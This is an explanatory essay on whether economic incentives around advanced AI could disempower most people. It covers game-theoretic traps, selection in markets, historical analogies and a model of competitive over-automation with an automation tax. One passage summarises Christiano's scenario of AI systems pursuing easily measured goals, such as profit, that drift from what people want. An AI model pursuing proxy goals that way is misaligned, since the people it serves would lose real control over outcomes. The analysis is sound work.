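# Do misaligned economic incentives around advanced AI lead to harm for society?

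## The claim, its premises and the basic terms

An incentive is a difference in payoff that gives an actor a reason to choose one action over another. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) predict that incentives alone could leave most people worse off, even if nobody intends harm. They expect that once AI can do most work, firms and governments pursuing their ordinary interests will have little reason to hire people, pay them well or educate them, and that people will have little power to object. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could gradually lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state in this way. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful actors will stop investing in people once their revenue comes from AI. Economists and AI researchers dispute both the premises and the conclusion.

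Opinions vary widely. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes an economist's version of the argument, but treats the harm as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve study. He contrasts this with milder views from other economists. Aghion, Jones and Jones model AI as a source of very fast growth, while Acemoglu and Johnson expected in 2023 that it would lower many people's wages without causing mass joblessness. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a broad "replacement doctrine". People who hold it expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and political order. Some of them are optimistic, while others fear an extreme concentration of wealth. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the scenarios in which people lose power gradually, and points out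 that they all assume technical progress continues uninterrupted as this happens.

### Incentives, externalities and dominant strategies

Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, imagined a lake full of competing fish farms, and a version with two farms is enough to define the terms. Each farm earns $1,000 a month before costs. Its waste fouls the water and costs every farm on the lake, itself included, $200 a month. A filter stops the waste and costs $300 a month to run. The monthly profits are then:

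| | Farm B filters | Farm B does not filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Farm A filters** | A $700, B $700 | A $500, B $800 |
| **Farm A does not filter** | A $800, B $500 | A $600, B $600 |

If B filters, A earns $700 with a filter and $800 without one. If B does not filter, A earns $500 with a filter and $600 without one. Leaving the filter off earns A $100 more in either case, so it is A's dominant strategy, the choice that pays an actor best whatever the others do. The same is true for B, so both leave their filters off and earn $600 each, although each would earn $700 if both filtered.

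The $200 that A's waste costs B is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and that the actor does not count. The $300 filter would prevent $200 of damage to A's own business, so A's private return is −$100. It would prevent $400 of damage to the two farms together, so the social return is +$100. This kind of gap between private and social return creates a misaligned incentive, which is an incentive to do what is better for the actor but worse for the group or society affected.

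More farms make the gap wider. If there are *n* farms, a filter costs *c*, and one farm's waste costs every farm *d*, the private return on a filter is *d* − *c* and the social return is *nd* − *c*. The trap exists whenever *c* lies between *d* and *nd*. In Alexander's version there are a thousand farms, a filter costs $300 and each farm's waste costs every farm $1, so a filter loses its owner $299 but gains the farms together $700. If nobody filters, nobody makes a profit. A voluntary pact does not obviously help, since a farmer who stays out while the others keep to it earns $999, instead of the $700 he would earn by joining.

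Economists' standard remedy is to make the actor pay for the externality. In the two-farm table, a tax of $200 on each unfiltered farm would make filtering the dominant strategy. Both owners would have reason to welcome the tax because both would end up $100 richer. People who regard the harms of AI as ordinary market failures have a similar remedy in mind.

The remedy is harder to impose if the waste harms only a village downstream. Each farm still does best by not filtering, but now the farms as a group do too, so they have good reason to oppose the tax. Whether anyone imposes it depends on how much power the villagers have. Drago and Laine describe a situation closer to this one, with workers and citizens in place of the villagers. They do not treat it as one more case of pollution because, in their account, the change that harms people also takes away much of their means of getting the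 harm corrected.

### Harm without malice, accident or a rebellious machine

Most discussion of AI risk used to sort harms into misuse, where somebody uses AI for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a "structural" perspective, which looks at how technology changes the situation in which people compete. In a case of misuse or accident, the risk could fall considerably if one user were less malicious or one engineer more careful. When the cause is structural, a change in one person's behaviour leaves the risk about the same, because somebody else in the same position would face the same pressure. The lake's pollution is structural by this test, because the water would be hardly cleaner if one farmer out of a thousand changed his behaviour.

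Real cases often combine these causes. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to make an emergency stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and that they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. On their account, the crash was an accident that incentives helped cause.

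The argument from incentives also differs from the better-known fear that an AI system will develop its own aims and seize power. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, notes that people could lose power even if developers keep AI systems from seeking it. The systems may do exactly what their owners ask, so Carvalho asks who controls the people who control the AI. Harms of this kind could end with a few people holding most of the power, or with no human holding it.

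### The four premises

No single author sets the argument out in quite this form, but the main versions share four premises.

1. AI makes most people's work dispensable.
2. Institutions serve people largely because they need them.
3. Competition stops actors from doing otherwise.
4. Votes, ownership and law will not make up for the loss in time.

These premises imply that most people lose leverage and are likely to fare worse. Leverage is the power people have over an institution because it would lose something if they withheld their cooperation.

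The loss of work that Drago and Laine have in mind has no precedent in earlier office technology. A laptop made an analyst more productive, but a firm still needed the analyst to use it. Drago and Laine imagine a system that does any junior employee's task 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. A firm would have little reason to keep the employee. Carvalho adds that when machines took over manual tasks, people could move up to work that needed intelligence, but that there may be no higher level of work to move to once machines do that as well. The premise depends on cost as well as ability, since a machine that can do a job but costs more than a worker would not make the worker dispensable.

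The claim that institutions serve people largely because they need them is about motives, and the word "largely" matters a great deal. Drago and Laine give two reasons why states and companies care about ordinary people: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power, by voting or by threatening the regime. Technology companies, for example, gave their programmers free meals and did their laundry because the programmers could leave for a competitor. But Drago and Laine also list the moral ideas of the Enlightenment and rising wealth, alongside incentives, as reasons why states have come to care more about their people over the past few centuries. AI should increase wealth, but its effect on moral ideas is hard to predict. The more of the improvement that ideas and wealth explain, the less reason there is to fear losing the incentive.

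The premise about competition is meant to rule out the possibility that a generous employer or government would keep supporting people it did not need. In Drago and Laine's account, a firm that keeps its junior staff out of kindness loses to a rival that does not. This is a process of selection in which actors with more competitive practices grow and the rest shrink, whatever anyone intends. This account is in some tension with Carvalho's version, in which a few AI companies come to dominate the world economy, because a company without serious rivals can be kind without being outcompeted. It may not want to be kind, but then the harm comes from its own preferences rather than from competition.

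Votes, ownership and law come last because they do not obviously depend on anyone's work. People without jobs can still vote and draw dividends from shares they own. Drago and Laine argue against relying on these protections, citing *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that every large reduction in inequality came through total war, revolution, state collapse or plague. Carvalho thinks elites would have no incentive to support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken voting and consumer choice themselves. The words "in time" matter because people who have lost the power to insist on a remedy may never get one.

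Someone who accepts that AI will replace most work can still reject the conclusion by denying any one of the other premises. For example, in Drago and Laine's best case, society resembles a richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where income from machines reaches everyone as income from oil does now. People there have less leverage than people today but live well, so the claim that losing leverage makes people worse off needs its own argument. Readers who find each premise plausible can also easily overestimate the chance that all four are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41% if they are independent, and could be anywhere from 20% to 80% if they are not.

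Several narrower harms require a misaligned incentive and some failure to correct it, but not AI that can replace most workers. Firms may automate more than is good for society if they ignore how dismissals harm other people, even in an economy where most people keep their jobs. Developers may neglect safety because they are racing each other, whatever happens to employment. A company may sell a product that exploits its users because doing so is profitable. Evidence for these harms is therefore not yet evidence for the larger claim.

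### Where the argument comes from

The idea that a society can be stuck with an outcome nobody wants is much older than AI, but three essays shaped the present argument. Alexander collected examples of competition that leaves every competitor worse off, and stressed that such a system can endure even if all its members, including its leaders, hate it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe brought this thinking into AI policy and named the displacement of labour among the possible structural effects. In the same year the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a slow failure in which AI pursues goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or reported satisfaction, until these no longer match what people care about. In his account, states that try to slow this process fall behind economically and militarily. He assumes that developers fail to make AI systems try to do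 what people want. In the first four months of 2025, Kulveit and colleagues, Carvalho, and Drago and Laine shifted the argument's emphasis from the goals of AI systems to the incentives of the people and institutions that use them.

### What AI can do in December 2026

The first premise looks less remote now than it did in 2023. Amadori and colleagues cite measurements by the evaluation group METR in which the length of task that AI could complete alone grew from 30 seconds in March 2023 to 15 minutes in February 2025. By December 2026 the best models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Acemoglu and Johnson based their 2023 forecast on an expectation of limited progress that now looks mistaken, though their broader point that institutions help to decide who gains from a new technology still holds. Success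 at software also does not show how much of nursing, building or management AI can take over, or at what price.

### A pressure is not yet a prediction

"There is a pressure towards X" means that somebody stands to gain by doing X. "X will happen" adds that this gain outweighs everything that pushes the other way. The writers who make the argument mostly distinguish between these claims. Drago and Laine describe what happens "if we do nothing" and reject the view that the path is inevitable. They also list things that could slow automation, including regulation, union pressure and sceptical managers. Christiano, replying to comments on his essay, said that in his median outcome people avoid the catastrophe.

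How much concern for others it takes to resist a pressure depends on the costs and benefits. Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and that the outcome changes if they are only 95% selfish. On the simplest reading, a 95% selfish farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents. That is not enough to save the lake of a thousand farms, because the filter is then worth about $51 a month to him and still costs $300. He would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents before he switched it on. But a little concern for others might still help by making farmers willing to keep a pact they have signed or to shun a neighbour who breaks it.

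## When an incentive justifies a prediction

Predicting that someone will follow an incentive requires explaining how the incentive leads to the act. Writers on AI rely on three explanations. People may see that an action benefits them and choose it for that reason. Firms and states that happen to do what benefits them may outgrow the others, whether or not anyone understands why. And history may suggest that societies in a similar position have usually acted the same way. These explanations depend on different facts, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

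### Deliberate choice

Suppose a manager learns that an AI system can do a junior employee's work more cheaply, and dismisses the employee to raise profits. An observer could have predicted this only if the manager could see the gain, cared more about it than about the downsides of the dismissal, and had the authority to make the decision.

The gain may be hard to see in advance. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that when the future is uncertain, each option has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. If one option has the higher average profit and another the smaller risk of ruin, a manager cannot choose between them simply by aiming to maximise profit. Two managers who care only about money could therefore make opposite decisions about replacing the same department.

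A manager's interests may also differ from the firm's. A head of department whose salary rises with the number of staff has a reason to keep people the shareholders would rather let go. The economist Sidney Winter has long criticised textbook theory for treating a company as if it were one rational person (Winter (2016), *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*). He still thinks the textbooks are right that self-interest is a powerful force in social life, but he objects that they leave out how firms actually make decisions.

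Often the best choice also depends on what other people will do. The fish farmer can ignore this because he or she has a dominant strategy. But an AI company deciding whether to delay a risky product might prefer to delay if its rival delays and to release if its rival releases. If the rival has the same preferences, both companies delaying and both releasing are Nash equilibria, meaning that each company's choice is the best reply to the other's. The payoffs alone are then not enough to predict which equilibrium will occur.

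In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni doubts that analysts should assume an equilibrium at all. Writing about bargaining between advanced AI systems, he argues that analysts should ask what each party would believe about the other, and why. A bargainer may have a reason to commit before it learns the other side's demand, because the other side can demand more from a party that waits and adapts. If both bargainers reason this way, they can end up in a conflict that neither wanted. DiGiovanni adds that people often depart from equilibrium models in much simpler situations.

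*Rational Choice and Social Theory* (Satz and Ferejohn, 1994) argues that explanations from self-interest work best where the environment leaves people little room to act otherwise. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, explains that if a social position is strongly constrained, an observer can work out the interests of whoever occupies it without knowing that person's psychology. A firm in a fiercely competitive market, for example, has to keep its costs down or close, whatever its owner is like, whereas a shopper with money to spare can buy almost anything for almost any reason. Elsewhere, Ferejohn and Satz allow that a single account of what drives people's choices may hold only for some kinds of choice.

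On this view, we can more confidently predict how cheap AI will change the behavior of a supermarket with thin margins than that of a very profitable company whose founder controls the votes. The founder may well make the same choice as the supermarket, but predicting that requires evidence about the founder.

### Selection without intention

Suppose every manager in an industry sincerely promises never to replace staff with machines. Alchian's theory still gives a reason to expect fewer staff. In his example, wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he does not adjust his workforce in response. Firms that already used less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive. The average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine, even though no firm has changed its methods.

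Alchian illustrated the idea with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads chosen at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An observer with a map of the stations can predict which road will still have traffic the next day, even though the travellers don't know where the petrol is. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic will move there too, although no traveller has changed course.

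According to the theory, a firm survives by making a profit. To do that, it has to do better than its actual competitors, but it may still fall far short of the best that any firm could do. If no firm in the industry has tried running without junior staff, selection cannot favour that practice, even if it would have been profitable.

Milton Friedman went further in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a firm will prosper if it behaves as though it maximised its returns and will lose resources if it does not, whatever determines its behaviour, even "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". He concluded that economists need not check how firms decide before assuming that they maximise profits. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* calls this the extreme form of the argument, since Alchian had claimed only that the relatively better firms would win.

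Winter tested Friedman's claim in his 1964 doctoral dissertation and found that it depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. Tokumaru sets out the main ones in *Innovation and Organization*. The first is that firms have lasting traits. Selection takes time, and a firm that changed its policy at random every year would never keep one long enough for selection to act on it. Winter therefore distinguished a firm's rule from the action the rule produces in particular circumstances. A firm that always adds 20% to its costs may charge the same price as a profit-maximiser in this year's market, and so survive alongside it. If conditions change, the same rule may produce a bad price, but the firm will disappear only if the new conditions last long enough. Meanwhile, new firms with equally poor rules may enter the industry.

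While skilled labour is scarce, an employer who treats staff well out of principle may behave the same way as one who does so because it is profitable, so competition has had no chance to select between them. We can therefore infer little from the survival of today's firms about how many owners would keep paying people they no longer needed. If AI makes skilled labour less scarce, competition would only then begin to select between the two kinds of employer.

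Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that firms also act on their environment. They advertise, lobby and try to reduce the uncertainty they face, so an economist who knows what a firm needs to survive today may not know what it will need once everyone has reacted. For example, firms that would lose from full automation might persuade a legislature to restrict it.

Later work has given selection some formal support, with large qualifications. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that can grow only by reinvesting their own earnings. Under reasonable conditions, a firm that maximises profits takes over from a less profitable one whose owner is equally patient. But as the winners grow, their output changes prices, and this can change which firms are most profitable. The economy may then keep cycling, and may waste resources as it does so. When the model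 includes outside investors with differing beliefs, some poorly run firms survive indefinitely because mistaken investors keep funding them. So selection for profit does not guarantee that the economy will be efficient, or that a firm that is too generous or too eager to automate will fail.

### How long selection takes

How long a new practice takes to spread depends heavily on the size of the advantage it gives. If firms with the practice grow faster than the rest by a constant rate *r*, compounded continuously, the ratio of their size to everyone else's grows at rate *r*. For their share to rise from 1% to half the total, this ratio must grow 99-fold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1. This takes ln(99)/*r* years, or about 4.6/*r*.

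| Yearly growth advantage | From 1% to half | From 10% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 230 years | 110 years |
| 5% | 92 years | 44 years |
| 20% | 23 years | 11 years |

An advantage of 2% a year is valuable to shareholders, but selection would take 230 years to spread the practice, and laws, technology and the firms themselves would change many times in that period. A prediction that selection will spread a practice by 2040 is justified only if the advantage is far larger or the practice is already common.

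A large saving on wages may give a firm only a small advantage in growth. Imagine a firm with $100 of capital and $100 of yearly revenue that spends $10 a year on junior staff. If AI does their work for 80% less, the firm saves $8 a year. Even if it reinvests the whole saving, it grows only 8 percentage points faster than a rival that keeps its staff. At that rate, firms like it would need about 57 years to go from 1% of the industry to half. It would take less time if they used the savings to cut prices and win customers from their rivals, or if AI also improved the product.

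Other factors can slow or misdirect selection. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition between organisations takes a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often survive if they become established early. It also describes Barnett's work on large organisations whose standing protects them from failure even when they compete poorly. Long survival does not prove merit either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, though the players in the lead would have shown no skill.

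Economic change is faster than this mostly because firms copy each other. Alchian expected firms to imitate whatever successful firms had in common, since they could rarely work out the best policy. A practice can spread through an industry this way in a few years, long before any firm goes bankrupt. But firms may copy the wrong thing. If a successful company has dismissed its junior staff, its rivals may do the same even if the success came from a better product. The spread of a practice is therefore weaker evidence that it is profitable than Friedman's argument implies, though people who lose their jobs because of it are no better off if it turns out to be unprofitable.

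### Benefit alone explains nothing

A prediction that a group will bring about an outcome needs a mechanism as well as evidence that the group would gain. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Jon Elster complained that Marxists often explained an institution by its benefits to the ruling class without showing that anyone had set it up for that purpose, or that some process kept it in place because of those benefits. Many things benefit somebody by accident. Even if mass unemployment would keep wages low, and employers like low wages, no single employer can create it, and one who tried would bear the whole cost and share the gain with competitors.

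The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that we can have good evidence that a thing exists because of its effects before we know how the effects explain it. Naturalists could reasonably believe that birds had hollow bones because these helped them fly, long before Darwin explained the connection. This seems right, but the naturalists had many species to compare. Someone predicting the effects of a new technology has no such comparisons, so they need a mechanism more than the naturalists did.

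Elster's objection has less force against the main argument about AI, because the harm it predicts is mostly a by-product. Drago and Laine need each employer to prefer a cheaper machine, which is an ordinary motive with an ordinary mechanism. They don't need employers to want a powerless population. The objection has more force against the claim that elites will block a remedy because they would gain as a group from blocking it. A member of the elite who leaves the lobbying to others gets the same benefit, so the claim requires an account of how elites organise.

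### Patterns in history

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that incentives have shaped societies in the long run, even though cultures and institutions are slow to change. They offer historical evidence beyond the much-studied record of states rich in oil and minerals.

Part of this evidence comes from the historian Ian Morris, who argued in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that a society's way of obtaining energy shapes its values. Almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, while foraging societies had mostly been neither. Industrial states did better with efficient markets, educated workers and enough freedom for scientists and entrepreneurs. Drago and Laine note that the less patriarchal farming societies mostly used hoes, whereas ploughs gave an advantage to people with strong upper bodies. Such variation supports the claim that incentives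 influenced the outcome, because the outcome changed when the incentive did.

They also draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (Morgan MacInnes et al., International Studies Quarterly, 2024), which treats competition between states as a form of selection. In this picture, each possible society has a level of welfare and a level of competitiveness, and rivals conquer or outgrow any society that isn't competitive enough. A new technology makes new kinds of society possible. Competition improves people's lives if the most competitive of these are good to live in. But if they are bad to live in, they raise the level of competitiveness that every state needs to survive, and the pleasanter societies no longer reach it. People may end up worse off even though the technology would also have allowed a better society than any before.

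Metalworking first concentrated power and then spread it. Bronze was effective but scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with it. Iron was common enough to arm mass infantries, which replaced the chariot elites, and economic inequality fell.

States plausibly respond to pressure from rivals. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over the past two hundred years, countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had advantages over other kinds of political organisation, partly because they rationalised their economies and could wage war more effectively. Neither finding shows whether the winning states treated their people better or worse.

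The historical argument explains the past better than it predicts the effects of AI. Bronze and iron had opposite effects, so the pattern is only that technology can shift power. Applying it to AI requires knowing whether AI resembles bronze or iron, and we can't learn that from history. There are also fewer independent cases than there appear to be. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but industry spread from Britain by trade, conquest and imitation, so the countries that followed were not separate cases. Some cases fit the pattern only in part. The Soviet Union educated its workers and competed with richer states for decades without free elections or free markets, and the Assyrian kings used iron weapons to build a highly centralised empire.

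A strong tendency can also take a long time to have its effect. Thousands of years passed between the first farms and the first large states, so even a tendency that strong may not help predict what happens between 2026 and 2040.

### Cases where incentives misled

The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed perhaps a third to a half of the population within a few years. Workers became scarce, so one might have predicted that they would win higher wages and more freedom. In much of western Europe they did, and serfdom continued to fade. In eastern Europe, lords later tied peasants to the land more tightly than before.

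*The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar, 1970) explains why scarcity could have this second effect. Where land is plentiful and workers are few, peasants can leave to farm their own land, so a landowner cannot live off their labour unless the state stops them from leaving. This fits Russia, where a law code of 1649 permanently bound peasants to the land, but Domar acknowledged that it does not fit western Europe after the plague. *Agrarian Class Structure and Economic Development in Pre-Industrial Europe* (Brenner, 1976) argues that the balance of power between lords and peasants explains both outcomes, which population could not. Western villages had long organised against their lords, while villages east of the river Elbe were weaker.

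*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models both forces together. Labour scarcity makes each worker's output more valuable, so an employer gains more by using force. It also gives workers better alternatives elsewhere, which makes force less effective. Either effect can be larger. A forecaster in 1350 who considered only the workers' incentives would have done well in England and badly in Poland. If AI makes labour abundant, both effects reverse. Workers have worse alternatives, but employers also have less to gain by coercing them, so a return to serfdom is not the obvious prediction.

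People have also wrongly inferred from incentives that shared resources would be ruined. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes herdsmen who ruin an open pasture because each gains by adding one more animal. They face the same incentive as the fish farmers. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) collects cases in which the users of a pasture, forest or irrigation system avoided ruining it, sometimes for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. The villagers watched one another and fined those who broke the rules.

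Hardin was right that each villager had an incentive to add a cow, but he left out the villagers' incentive and ability to change the rules. Ostrom also described failures, though. In the successes she described, users tended to know who had a right to the resource, see what others took, and have a say in the rules. A handful of AI companies might be able to watch one another in this way. It is harder to imagine thousands of employers in many countries doing so when each decides whom to hire.

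A small experiment shows that even the direction of an incentive's effect can be hard to predict. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres began to charge 10 shekels, then less than $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. Lateness roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine about three months later.

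Parents had probably felt obliged to be on time out of consideration for the teachers, then came to see the fine as the price of a service. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered another explanation, that so small a fine taught parents how little the centre could do to them. On either explanation, the money was only part of what parents stood to gain or lose. A fine of 500 shekels would surely have brought most parents in on time, so the study does not show that incentives are weak. It does suggest caution about predictions that rest on a small difference in money, particularly where people already feel some obligation. Many employers feel such an obligation to their staff, but the saving from a machine that costs 80% less than an employee is more like a fine of 500 shekels than the small fine the parents faced.

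### Predictions that people act on

A prediction about society may affect its own outcome by changing what people do. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1936) took an example from Marx, who had predicted that wealth would become concentrated and the masses ever poorer. Merton thought that socialist preaching based on this prediction helped workers to organise, and that their unions then slowed the process Marx had described.

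In the same way, warnings about AI could prevent the harm they predict, and most people who issue them hope they will. But a forecast can also help cause what it predicts. If managers read that every competitor will soon have replaced its junior staff, they may rush to replace their own.

This makes the warnings hard to test. If the harm never comes, supporters can claim that people listened, and critics can claim that there was never any danger. Forecasters can reduce the problem by predicting what will happen where nobody intervenes. For example, if only some countries tax or restrict automation, the harm should appear sooner in the others.

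### When to be confident

A prediction based on an incentive deserves confidence to the extent that the following hold:

1. The forecaster can name who will act, and that actor's gain is large compared with everything else the actor cares about, including the law and other people's opinion.
2. Actors who decline would soon lose their business or their office, so that their character makes little difference.
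3. Nobody with comparable power has a strong incentive to push the other way.
4. The people who would be harmed cannot change the rules before the harm is done.
5. If the prediction relies on selection, some actors already follow the practice and will keep to it, and their advantage is large enough for the time available. Growth from 1% to half requires the yearly advantage multiplied by the number of years to reach about 4.6.
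6. If it relies on history, the cases include those that do not fit, and the forecaster can explain why the same cause should operate again.

Few predictions about AI meet all of these. The claim that firms in competitive markets will use AI for tasks it does much more cheaply meets most of them. The claim that governments will then let their citizens fall into poverty meets fewer, because it depends on what voters, officials and owners do.

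Some observations would count against even a well-supported prediction. Firms that keep their junior staff might still be growing as fast as similar firms that don't, several years after the cheaper system became available. Outcomes might also differ widely between countries with the same technology, as they did between England and Poland after the plague, which would suggest that institutions affect outcomes more than the incentive does.

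## Whether competition makes firms automate too much

Firms in competitive markets will probably use AI for most work that it does much more cheaply than people. Society may gain from this, because cheaper production can lower prices and free people to do something else. But *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms will replace more workers than is good even for the firms' owners. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own. If this is right, some limit on automation would make the owners as a group better off.

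### The layoff model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model *N* identical firms that sell the same product. Each worker does one task for a wage *w*. AI can do the task for *c*, so replacing the worker saves the firm *s* = *w* − *c*. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, and firms start with the easiest. Once a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks, adapting AI to the next task costs *ka*, where *k* measures how quickly this cost rises.

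A replaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage *w* from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the firms' product, so each replacement reduces the firms' combined sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*. The *N* firms split these sales equally, so the firm that replaced the worker bears only ℓ/*N* of the loss, and the rest is an externality that falls on the other firms.

Automating one more task changes a firm's profit by *s* − ℓ/*N* − *ka*, so the firm automates until this reaches zero, at *a* = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If the owners of all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop at *a* = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*, which is lower by ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. The level a firm chooses alone does not depend on its rivals' choices, so choosing it is a dominant strategy. Even a firm that expects its rivals' layoffs to hurt its sales still gains by automating.

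Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, workers spend half their income on the product, replaced workers recover 30% of their wage, *k* is 1 and there are five firms. Then *s* is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. Each firm automates 0.7 − 0.07 = 63% of its tasks, while the owners acting together would choose 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%. When every firm automates a share *a*, profit per task rises by (*s* − ℓ)*a* − *ka*²/2. This is 0.061 at 35% and 0.022 at 63%, so the firms get only 36% of the gain they could have had.

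A firm that stopped at 35% while the other four automated 63% would do worse still, losing 0.017 per task compared with no automation. An agreement among all five firms to stop at 35% would also be fragile, because a firm that broke it and automated 63% would gain 0.100 per task instead of 0.061.

More competition widens the gap, because each firm bears a smaller part of the sales it destroys:

| Number of firms | Tasks each firm automates | Share of the possible profit gain kept | Tax per task that closes the gap |
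|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 75% | 0.175 |
| 5 | 63% | 36% | 0.28 |
| 20 | 68% | 10% | 0.33 |
| Very many | 70% | 0% | 0.35 |

The joint optimum is only the level of automation that a cartel of owners would choose. At that level, workers' total income falls by about a quarter, compared with 44% when five firms compete. With these numbers, a government that gave workers' income even half the weight of profits would permit no automation.

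In the basic model, cheaper AI does not widen the gap between the competitive rate of automation and the joint optimum, because it raises both equally. AI that produces more per task does widen it, because each firm hopes to win sales from its rivals, but these gains cancel out when all firms do the same. However, owners end up poorer than if nobody had automated only if the saving is small compared with the lost sales. In this example, if fitting AI to tasks cost nothing, AI would have to cost more than 65% of the wage for that to happen, whereas the system Drago and Laine imagine costs at most 20%. This most extreme version of the trap therefore fits mediocre AI better than very cheap AI.

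### The automation tax and its rivals

A tax of 0.28 on each automated task makes the five firms pay for the sales they take from one another. Automating one more task is then worth 0.7 − 0.28 − 0.07 − *a*, which reaches zero when *a* is 35%. The tax on automating a $50,000-a-year job would be $14,000 a year. If the government returned the money to the firms in equal lump sums, they would keep the whole joint gain. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think retraining would be a better use of the money. If retraining raised η, each replacement would reduce spending by less and the tax could fall.

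The tax office would have to find out how many tasks each firm had automated, and firms might move the work abroad. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several alternatives that are easier to define, including taxes on computing power and on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies often bill. But these taxes would also fall on AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

Most other remedies do not close the gap. A tax on profits takes the same fraction however much a firm automates, so the most profitable level of automation stays the same. Even if firms had to give workers all their profits, they would automate 58% of tasks in the example. If four of the five firms formed a binding pact, those four would automate 42% and the fifth would still automate 63%.

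Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also conclude that a universal basic income cannot close the gap. Everyone would receive the payment whether or not they had a job, so it would raise sales by a fixed amount without changing what a firm gains from replacing one more worker. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, objects in a guest article for Forward Future that their argument assumes its conclusion. He argues that people with a secure income can afford to retrain, start a business or wait for a better job, all of which would raise η.

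Suppose he is right, and a basic income raises η from 0.3 to 0.5. Firms would then automate 65% of tasks, slightly more than before, but the joint optimum would rise from 35% to 45%, so the gap would shrink from 28 percentage points to 20. A basic income could therefore make automation less harmful without slowing it. It could also lower η if people used it to stay out of work for longer. Santens points to Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect on overall employment there. This is some evidence against a large fall in work, but it does not show that a basic income helps people who lose their jobs regain their old earnings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also warn against treating their result as a judgment on every kind of basic income.

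### Where the money goes

The example assumes that workers spend half their income on the product of the firms that employ them. No single industry comes close to this, so the figure is plausible only if the "sector" is something like a whole economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that using one sector understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry also hurt sales in others. But in a whole economy, somebody receives the money that firms save on wages and the money they pay for AI, and in the basic model none of it returns to the firms as sales.

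Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, uses this point to argue against a popular scenario by Citrini Research in which AI layoffs cause an economic crisis by 2028. Every dollar of output is a dollar of income for someone. If workers' share of income fell from 56% to 46%, the owners of capital would receive the difference. They would spend some of it and save the rest, and savings pay for investment such as data centres. Albrecht adds that falling prices would limit a downturn, because people buy more of what becomes cheap.

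In an extension of their model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits on the product. If owners spend half, the five firms automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%, and the joint optimum stays at 35%. Falling wages also slow automation, because they reduce what a firm saves by automating a task. If automation pushed the wage down from 1 to 0.8, the five firms would automate about 44% of tasks. This would not help workers much, because those who kept their jobs would be poorer too.

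A deeper problem is that the basic model holds each firm's output fixed, so lost sales take the form of lower prices, and customers save what the sellers lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure the loss in money incomes, which leaves out this saving. When they discuss more productive AI, they concede that their measure understates what people can consume. Some of the waste is real, since the economy loses whatever an idle worker could have produced. But that waste arises because the worker finds no new job, and it can occur even where a firm has no competitors.

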